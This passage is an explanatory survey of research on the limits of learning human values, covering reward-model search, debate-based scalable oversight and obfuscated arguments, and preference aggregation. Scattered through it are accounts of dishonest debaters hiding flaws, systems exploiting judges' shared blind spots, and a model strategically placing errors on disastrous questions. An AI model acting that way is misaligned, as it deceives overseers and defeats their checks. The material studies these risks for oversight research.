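Reliable verdicts on unfinished work are hard to obtain, and small errors in them can build up. In one example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), the checker reacts one step late. A method that only moves forward cannot use its warnings, because they come after the bad step. The paper's algorithm can use them because it sometimes deletes its last step and tries again. For a broad class of errors, its accuracy does not decline as replies get longer. This result does not cover every kind of error,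 and *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that search with an approximate reward model can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### Other routes and imperfect rewards

Foster and colleagues' lower bound assumes that the learner can find good replies only by sampling. A hospital that knew the five weights might not need a language model to write the rota, because it could give them to scheduling software that builds a rota directly from the constraints. Many scheduling problems are NP-hard, but good software solves many realistic ones. The bound is more relevant to tasks like writing a letter of condolence, for which nobody has a comparable program.

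SpannerSampling also depends on fixed, linear features. If training changes the features, the test for whether a pair is new no longer works as described, and extending the algorithm to such models is an open problem. The scores can be noisy as long as they are right on average. Comparisons can replace scores, but the proven bound on the number of judgments then grows by a factor exponential in R_max, like the one SE-POPO avoids.

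The assumption most likely to fail is that the reward source is right on average. Developers often search with a learned reward model, and poor coverage then makes the results worse as well as the search slower. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee a loss below ¼√(C × e²), however many samples it draws. Here *C* is an average version of the coverage coefficient, and *e*² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's replies. If *e*² is 0.0001, this bound is 0.025 when *C* is 100 and 0.25 when *C* is 10,000. Developers therefore need a more accurate reward model when they are looking for rarer replies.

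Huang and colleagues tested picking the highest-scoring of many sampled replies on a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell. With their alternative method, which limits how strongly the search can favour rare replies, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining reduces the computation needed to find good replies by making them more common. If it raises the chance of a good rota from one in a million to one in a hundred, the search takes about ten thousand times fewer samples. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning to predict text has this effect. It proves that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction error, and without depending on the length of the text. In one experiment, however, coverage sometimes got worse while the prediction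 error kept falling. The results concern coverage of the kinds of text in the training data, so a type of reply practically absent from the data may stay rare.

Researchers disagree about how far later training can go beyond the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly reweights replies the model already gives, and can reduce the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This is compatible with the lower bound, because the base model may still have a small chance of success. If it succeeded once in a thousand tries on average, it would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and training may draw enough samples to find the rare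 success. Practice on easier problems may also help with harder ones.

The number of judgments in these bounds depends on the features and the required accuracy, not on coverage, so it does not fall when the base model writes good rotas more often. Pretraining can lower the number in other ways, by supplying better features or a useful prior about what people want (a later section covers what language models learn about this). But a base model that writes many kinds of rota well would serve a hospital that wants rested nurses and one that wants the lowest wage bill equally well, so someone still has to tell the assistant which of these its hospital wants.

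## What if the right judgment is costly for people to work out?

Developers usually want a person's considered judgment, meaning what the person would conclude with more time, more facts or expert help. A hospital manager who glances at a rota and approves it might reject it after checking it against the rules on rest. People then have to do work to produce a correct label before any machine learning starts, whereas so far we have assumed that a label measures, perhaps noisily, a value the person already has.

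### Ten minutes for 10,000 lines

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant and pays programmers to accept or reject its programs, each 10,000 lines long. A careful reader who covers 300 lines an hour would need about 33 hours to review one, but the company allows ten minutes, enough for 50 lines. Some programs contain one line that writes customers' passwords to a public log. Every reviewer would reject a program on seeing that line, but someone who reads 50 lines has a 0.5% chance of seeing it.

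The reviewers therefore accept 99.5% of the leaking programs. A learner given a million of their labels would learn very precisely what programmers think after ten minutes, which is the wrong thing to learn. Taking a majority vote over many reviewers removes independent errors, but it makes this problem worse because nearly all of them make the same mistake. The Massart model does not cover this case either, since it requires error rates below one half.

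The company could instead reject a program if any reviewer objects. Two hundred reviewers who each read a different 50 lines would find the leak, but together they would spend the same 33 hours. If the leak comes from two distant lines that are harmless separately, no reviewer would see both. Checking every pair of 50-line sections would take about 6,600 hours.

Each program already contains everything that determines its correct label, but reviewers haven't done the reading needed to work it out. This looks to the company like a shortage of good data because its labels are wrong. In a thousand hours, reviewers can produce either 6,000 quick labels or 30 careful ones.

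### When reflection changes the values

Someone with ten minutes to judge a city plan may want a short commute but have no time for the traffic calculation that would show whether the plan provides one. Their value is fixed, so the calculation would determine the right label. But they might also come to love quiet streets after reading a good essay about them, or lively streets if they had read a different essay first. More computation could predict each essay's effect on them, but it could not determine which one they should read.

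Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition faces this difficulty. The proposal is roughly that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This defines a single target only if different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. If they don't, someone has to choose which way to use, much as someone has to choose an error model.

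Even a fixed standard may be too hard to apply perfectly. Stenseke examines consequentialist, rule-based and virtue ethics and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable, especially for an agent that must meet the ideal exactly. A more modest target would be the verdict ten experts would reach in a month.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes such a target as a large computation, M, that uses the answers of a human, H, to small questions. For the program, M might combine someone's answers about every line and every pair of connected functions. The result, M(H), is well defined even if M is too large for anyone to run. The problem is to work out what M(H) would be from a small number of human answers.

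### Two debaters and a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for rival answers while a person judges the debate. In a debate about the 10,000-line program, one system, the critic, might claim that a function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the code could trace the function and cite the documentation of a library the function uses, and the critic might reply that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge could check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

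The theory models the person judging as a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, such a judge can solve problems in P. It can also solve problems in NP if someone supplies an answer with evidence that is quick to check. Two debaters extend its reach to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory but unlimited time. Irving and colleagues proved that for each of these problems there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many turns, gives the correct answer.

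Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes there are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but one of them, Alice, claims 173. She has to split her total into a count for the numbers below 512 and a count for the rest, and she says 97 and 76. The true counts are 97 and 75, so her opponent, Bob, disputes the second. Alice then splits that count in the same way. After ten splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. Two hundred splits are enough to settle a dispute about how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, whereas the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

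Judging a debate can also require very little reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to one step as wrong. For a calculation with a billion elementary steps, the judge reads about 33 bits, of which 30 give the step's location and three show whether it follows from its inputs.

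These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally, and that the judge answers the final small question correctly. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true counts. Irving and colleagues hoped that in practice it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said this was an empirical matter. They ran one small test, in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate. The debaters could see the whole image, so neither had a hard search to do.

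### A flaw that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computation may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors. An honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But if they could reliably tell which, here and each time the range of possible factors was split again, they could factor the number.

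Barnes and Christiano expected that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater keeps adding plausible supporting claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After enough additions, the argument probably contains several false claims, and neither side knows which ones.

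Honest arguments can look the same. Less than half of one honest argument about physics came to about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step checked is correct, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. If one step in a million is wrong, checking a step at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake.

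Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited, people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold unless many steps fail. An expert may be right for reasons that take an enormous number of steps to explain to a layperson. An alternative called doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out the complete argument in a form people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own calculation is short.

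### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the critic's task easier. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the last level, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate. If Alice was right about whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

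Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives every part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains little. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to find the false part.

An honest Alice can win if she can answer every question that her breakdown raises and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. A July 2026 revision introduced this definition after three new co-authors found an error in the original.

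For example, if 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it, so ρ is about 4. A proof with 1,000 steps, all necessary, has a ρ of 1,000. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish sound unstable arguments from obfuscated ones.

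With a ρ of 4 and five levels of claims, the theorem guarantees that 95% of answers are correct only if both conditions hold on all but about two questions in a million.

Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. That term alone is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

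### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the estimator. Alice now states which of her smaller claims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks one claim at random for further debate. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her but fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If she says that 50 do, a single false claim may be enough to make her conclusion wrong, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it, so he objects that her argument is too sensitive.

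If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would expose it with 99% probability, while checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgments. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. Alice still has to know the answers to her own smaller questions.

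Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step of the best available breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown. This assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the protocol cannot inspect how people reach their answers.

The password leak is a bad case for all these methods. "No line leaks a password" is true only if it is true of all 10,000 lines, so ρ is 10,000 and random checks save no work. The coding system would need a more redundant argument, such as a large set of tests, many of which would fail if there were a leak.

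Redundancy can make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They use a single untrusted system and require a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers changes. If the result can withstand changes to 1% of the answers, it can be false only if more than 1% of them are false, and checking about 460 answers at random will find at least one false answer with 99% probability. The system must also prove that the result follows from the answers. No such method can work efficiently for every computation, because some depend on every answer being right.

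In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of human judgments needed to check an AI's work by restoring the AI to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. In their experiment, a simple digit classifier stood in for the human. Checking a computation took a median of about 76 calls to the classifier, even when running the computation directly would have taken 67 million. The guarantee fails if the AI has any memory that survives the rewinding.

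### Mistakes that people share

Experiments with real judges are less conclusive. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several studies found that judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and attributes part of that success to knowledge that the human evaluators had and the models lacked. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

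Theorems about debate usually assume that people answer the final small questions correctly. Irving's 2025 proposal assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. One debater, Bob, may then change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument survives every such change.

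The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect that when developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will similarly tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

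Bowkis and colleagues also argue that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose each of the 66 supporting studies has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is below one in ten million. If the studies all rely on the same dataset, that chance can be 5%. A judge who sees 66 separate studies may not know which figure applies.

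### What the UK institute asks of theorists

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built much of its alignment agenda around these gaps. It looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method will produce a system with some property, such as honesty, given enough good human data, training time and model capacity. It expects to combine these proofs with experiments, since a proof about ideal play gives little information about a system that training has not brought close to it.

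UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether the estimator can work with less computation, and whether a polynomial-time procedure could construct it under natural assumptions. It also asks how to tell when pieces of evidence are independent, and how to stop debaters from exploiting systematic human errors. Another problem is to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate could still draw out a system's best guess on a question it cannot settle.

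One question in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is whether theory can detect that training has stopped short of the equilibrium a proof describes. Another is how to keep the error rate at ε when a system is used on questions that differ from those in training. A third is whether the system could decline to answer unsafe questions without becoming useless.

Even a proven error rate may not rule out disastrous mistakes. Suppose a system answers a million questions with an error rate of 0.1%, and a wrong answer to any of 100 particular questions would be disastrous. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, the expected number of disastrous ones is 0.1. But a system that can control where its errors fall could get all 100 wrong and still stay within the 0.1% error rate. Standard learning theory treats errors as random draws from the data, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control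 them strategically.

UK AISI therefore asks theorists for ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. One simple idea in its agenda is to average over many outputs, so that no single answer takes effect on its own. Averaging is easy to imagine for forecasts but harder for a 10,000-line program, which has to run as a whole.

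## Does learning the values of many people change the answer?

Most of the results so far assume that every label is evidence about the same reward function. A company that trains a chat assistant collects comparisons from many people, who may want different things, and usually fits one Bradley–Terry reward to all the comparisons. The fit combines these people's preferences by a rule the company may never have considered.

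### What a single reward does with disagreement

Suppose a town could use an empty lot for a park, a library or a car park. Sixty percent of residents rank the plans in that order. The other 40% put the library first, the car park second and the park last. An AI system sees an unlimited number of comparisons, in each of which a random resident is shown two random plans and always picks the one they prefer.

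The park beats each of the other plans with 60% of the vote. But the library wins 40% of its comparisons with the park and all of those with the car park, so it wins 70% overall, while the park wins 60%. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the library a reward of 1.55, the park 1.24 and the car park 0, so a system that maximises this reward builds the library.

Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options this way if the data are unlimited, the pairs are random and each option can have any reward. This is because the best-fitting rewards predict the same number of wins for each option as it actually had. Options with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by wins. *Direct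 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same behaviour in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward function.

A Borda ranking depends on which options people compare. If the town drops the car park from the list, the park wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the park's supporters falsely rank the library last, the library's share of wins falls from 70% to 40%, and the park comes first.

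The fitted reward is also not an average of people's rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and get a reward of −1 from reading about the grant, while the other 20% get a reward of 50. Mentioning it then has an average reward of 9.2. If the low-income students got only 2, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so the data are identical.

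Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fit gives the right ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few people. *The Sign Estimator* describes a similar distortion, in which standard fitting gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

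### When majorities go in a circle

Now suppose the town has three groups:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Park | Library | Car park |
| 30% | Library | Car park | Park |
| 30% | Car park | Park | Library |

70% of residents prefer the park to the library, a different 70% prefer the library to the car park, and 60% prefer the car park to the park. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Every resident's ranking is consistent, but no reward function can match all three majorities, because the park would need a higher reward than the library, the library a higher one than the car park, and the car park a higher one than the park.

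The Bradley–Terry fit ranks the park first because it wins 55% of its comparisons, although most residents prefer the car park. If the groups were equal in size, each plan would win half of its comparisons. Even with more data, the fit would then give all three plans the same reward and predict a tie on every pair, when residents actually split two to one on each pair.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, some reward function matches every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. With three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produce a cycle.

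With many responses, cycles become almost certain under the paper's assumptions. Suppose three labelers each rank the responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. Any three responses then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of labelers that is at least three, the chance of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows. They extend this result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and labelers tend to rank heavier responses higher, if the weights stay within fixed bounds.

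They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. However, in the Luce model, the probability of preferring one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The majority of the whole population therefore always favours the response with the greater weight, and there are no cycles if the weights differ. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed number of labelers are asked, and their majorities on nearly equal responses depend partly on chance. For a given set of responses, a large enough panel would remove the cycles, so the limit is a shortage of data.

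A cycle like the town's comes from lasting differences between groups, so a larger panel would confirm the cycle rather than remove it. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such cycles occur in real populations, but their theorem does not measure how often they occur. A cycle may be harmless. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the best response is still clear.

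Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem of representing a cycle. It learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, then searches for a policy that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. For the town's three groups, that policy proposes the park 40% of the time, the library 20% and the car park 40%. Liu and colleagues prove that the method gives a mixture like this exactly when no single response beats all the others. With the town's original two groups, it would always propose the park, even though 40% of people rank it last. Mixing is reasonable for chat replies, which an assistant gives many times, but the town has only one lot and must settle on one use for it.

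### Disagreement that looks like noise

A developer may not know whether people disagree. Suppose annotators split evenly between a formal reply and a casual one. Each annotator may be choosing at random, half may firmly want one style and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many choices are collected.

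Asking the same people the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. If annotators split 60–40, two different people give different answers 48% of the time. If one person asked twice gives different answers only 10% of the time, most of the split comes from lasting differences between people. The gap between the two rates, here 38 percentage points, is half the paper's measure of lasting disagreement. A "no preference" button helps identify people who would otherwise answer arbitrarily.

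The distinction matters because a developer should average out random errors, offer different replies to people with firm but opposite tastes, and perhaps ask more questions if nobody has a clear preference. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based only on anonymous choices was little better than chance at selecting among these options, while a rule that also used repeated answers and abstentions was reliable. The method assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given their views, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it and appear to have a firmer preference than they do.

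Even if a developer knows that people differ, single comparisons may not reveal how. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have feature weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. With Bradley–Terry errors, the two halves cancel out and every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

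The remedy is to ask each person to choose the best of three. Suppose three replies have lengths of −1, 0 and 1 on some scale, and half of the people give length a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. These are the results with unlimited data:

| Population | Short reply chosen | Medium reply chosen | Long reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half want long replies, half want short ones | 48% | 5% | 48% |

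The medium reply ties with each of the others when people compare two at a time, but hardly anyone picks it as their favourite of the three. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 economics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that one three-way choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights if there are unlimited people. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that errors follow the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the options people see are unrelated to their tastes and that extreme weights are rare enough.

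Collecting many varied comparisons from each person would also work, because the developer could learn each person's weights separately. But the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of features, as in the sample bounds for a single person, and few annotators would answer thousands of questions.

Assuming unlimited people is a strong assumption, and a simulation in the same paper shows how much finite data can reduce the advantage. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice between short descriptions of behaviour. The algorithm alternated between estimating each user's personality and training a language model for each personality. For the two opposite personalities, choices among three descriptions raised accuracy from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the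 true personalities reached 76% and 77%. Part of the gap may also be computational, because this kind of algorithm depends on its starting guesses and can stop at a poor solution, as Chidambaram and colleagues note.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the learner's data, such as a person's identity or the instructions they received. In one public dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. A standard reward model trained on both preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around an assistant's safeguards. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of possible rewards for each reply, without data on which instructions each annotator had received. Scoring replies by the low end of that range reduced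 the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much communication agreement takes

Aran Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems must tell one another to reach agreement. In the framework of Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, there are *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives. Each objective *j* is a function *f*ⱼ that gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different information and different prior beliefs about the state. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every pair of agents *i* and *k* and every objective *j*,

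P(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ

Here Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the value that agent *i* expects for the objective, given what it knows at the end. If the objective is road safety, the agents might know how dangerous a junction would be at each level of traffic but expect different amounts of traffic. They agree once their estimates of the danger are probably within ε of each other.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

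M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, where ε is the smallest tolerance. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. A faster processor does not help because an agent cannot calculate what another agent knows but has not yet revealed. The bound is therefore a limit on communication, which makes it closer to a shortage of data than to a shortage of computation.

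For 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 660 million bits, ignoring the constant factor. Computers can send that in seconds. If the agents were all people and shared the work equally, each would have to supply 660,000 bits. At one yes-or-no answer every ten seconds, eight hours a day, this would take about 230 days.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, *M*, so it becomes exponential only if *M* does. This would happen if every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts needed its own objective, as in the first section's example where every salad had its own unrelated taste. If a few general objectives cover most situations, the bound is far lower.

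The method that Nayebi proves is sufficient needs far more communication than this lower bound. It takes on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where *D* is the number of possible states and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Suppose two agents discuss one objective that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, with a tolerance of 1% and a 5% chance of failure. The upper bound is about 5 billion messages and the lower bound is about 27 bits, again ignoring constants. Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with *D* for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first establish a common prior and each message changes beliefs only gradually.

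The agents in this framework share the same objectives but disagree about facts. The town's residents might agree on exactly what each plan would do and still rank the plans differently. The framework would cover their dispute only if they were all uncertain about some shared standard of what is best for the town.

### The alignment trilemma

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, arguing for an "alignment trilemma" in which no system trained on human feedback can at once represent diverse values accurately, be robust to attacks and changed conditions, and train in polynomial time. The abstract reports a proof that representing a global population with an error below 0.01 and a robustness failure rate below 0.001 takes on the order of 2ᵈ operations, where *d* is the number of dimensions of context.

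The paper defines the three properties but contains no such proof. It calls the central result an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and gives the exponential formula without deriving it. The formula appears to come from counting contexts, since *d* yes-or-no features have 2ᵈ combinations. That count is a lower bound on the work only if each combination needs separate treatment, which the paper does not argue. The paper also describes the search for the worst attack as NP-hard in general, but NP-hardness alone does not imply a running time of 2ᵈ.

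The paper's definitions are easier to satisfy than its argument suggests. A policy is representative if the system's estimate of its average value to people is within ε of the true average. If values lie between 0 and 1 and people can report them, a random sample of about 26,500 people is enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The paper estimates that 10 to 100 million samples are needed. It defines robustness in terms of a random disturbance, but the supposedly intractable calculation is for the worst one. About 4,600 random tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001.

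These figures are for checking one given policy, and finding a good policy may be much harder. The checking also requires people to report how much they value something, which comparisons alone do not provide. A trilemma might still hold under stronger definitions. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the resources needed. Their description of current practice does not depend on the proof. They say developers typically use about a thousand annotators from similar backgrounds because such people agree more, which makes training easier but leaves out other people's values.

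### Data, calculation and the choice of a rule

A town or a developer that wants to act on many people's values has to learn what each group wants, calculate a joint decision, and choose a rule for combining preferences. Data can solve the problem of learning what each group wants. If a group makes up 1% of annotators, a random sample needs about 40,000 comparisons to include the 400 from that group needed to measure one reward difference well. Recruiting members of the group directly would reduce the total to 400, if the developer knows the group exists.

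The difficulty of the calculation depends on the rule. Computing a Borda count only requires adding up wins. John Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding this ranking is NP-hard. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, but good software can handle many realistic cases.

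Choosing the rule is a different kind of problem. Suppose the town knows exactly how much each of its three groups values each plan, on a common scale from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Value to the 40% group | Value to the 30% group that prefers the library | Value to the 30% group that prefers the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Library | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Car park | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The park has the highest Borda count. The car park has the highest average value, at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the library and 5.2 for the park. Chidambaram and colleagues combine models for different groups using a rule that minimises the largest loss any group suffers by not getting its favourite. The library comes first under this rule because its largest loss is 7, compared with 8 for the car park and 10 for the park. The town has complete data and can do the arithmetic by hand, but the three rules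 give different winners.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a joint ranking can meet four reasonable conditions. The rule has to work for every set of rankings and respect unanimous preferences, and no one person may dictate the result. The joint order of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violated this last condition when removing the car park from the list reversed the order of the park and the library. Rules based on average value avoid Arrow's theorem by using more than rankings, but they assume that one person's 10 is worth as much as another's.

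An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by treating people differently, for example by writing formally to those who prefer it, but it still needs enough information to tell who they are. Personalisation does not work for decisions that everyone has to share, such as how to use the lot or whether an assistant should help one person do something that harms another. Somebody has to choose a rule for those decisions and justify it to the people who would have done better under a different one.

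## What do experiments on language models show?

The theorems so far describe what could limit a value learner, and a developer could run two kinds of experiment to find out what does. The first trains a larger model on the same preference comparisons, or gives the model more time to reason before it judges. If the judgments improve, the comparisons contained information that the smaller computation didn't extract. The second changes the number or quality of the comparisons while keeping the model and the amount of computation fixed, so an improvement would show that the data were the limit.

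Published experiments rarely separate the effects of data and computation cleanly. A larger model uses more computation, but it has usually also learned more in pretraining. Developers often train on each preference comparison only once, so adding comparisons also adds training steps. A model may also stop improving for a reason that neither more data nor more computation would fix, such as disagreement among the people who labeled the data.

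### Fifteen million votes

On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, users vote answers up or down. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned these votes into about 15 million preference comparisons, each between two answers to the same question. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to predict which answer had more votes, then tried the models on 12 test sets from other sources. The table gives the effect of training on more votes:

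| What the tests measure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Picking the correct answer in maths, coding and science | No improvement | Improves on some tests, gets worse on others | Improves on all tests |
| Matching the preferences of people or of GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

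The middle row comes closest to showing that computation limits learning, because every model had the same votes and only the largest could make full use of them. But the largest model had probably also already learned more mathematics and science. A model that cannot follow a correct proof learns little from a vote for it, whether the model lacks the computation or the background.

### When the voters have different tastes

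The last row is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the raters behind the subjective tests like different styles. Many raters favour long answers with headings and lists, while the forum-trained models relied less on length and formatting the more votes they saw. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second rose slowly, so the models learned quickly that longer answers usually win but needed far more data to recognise the exceptions.

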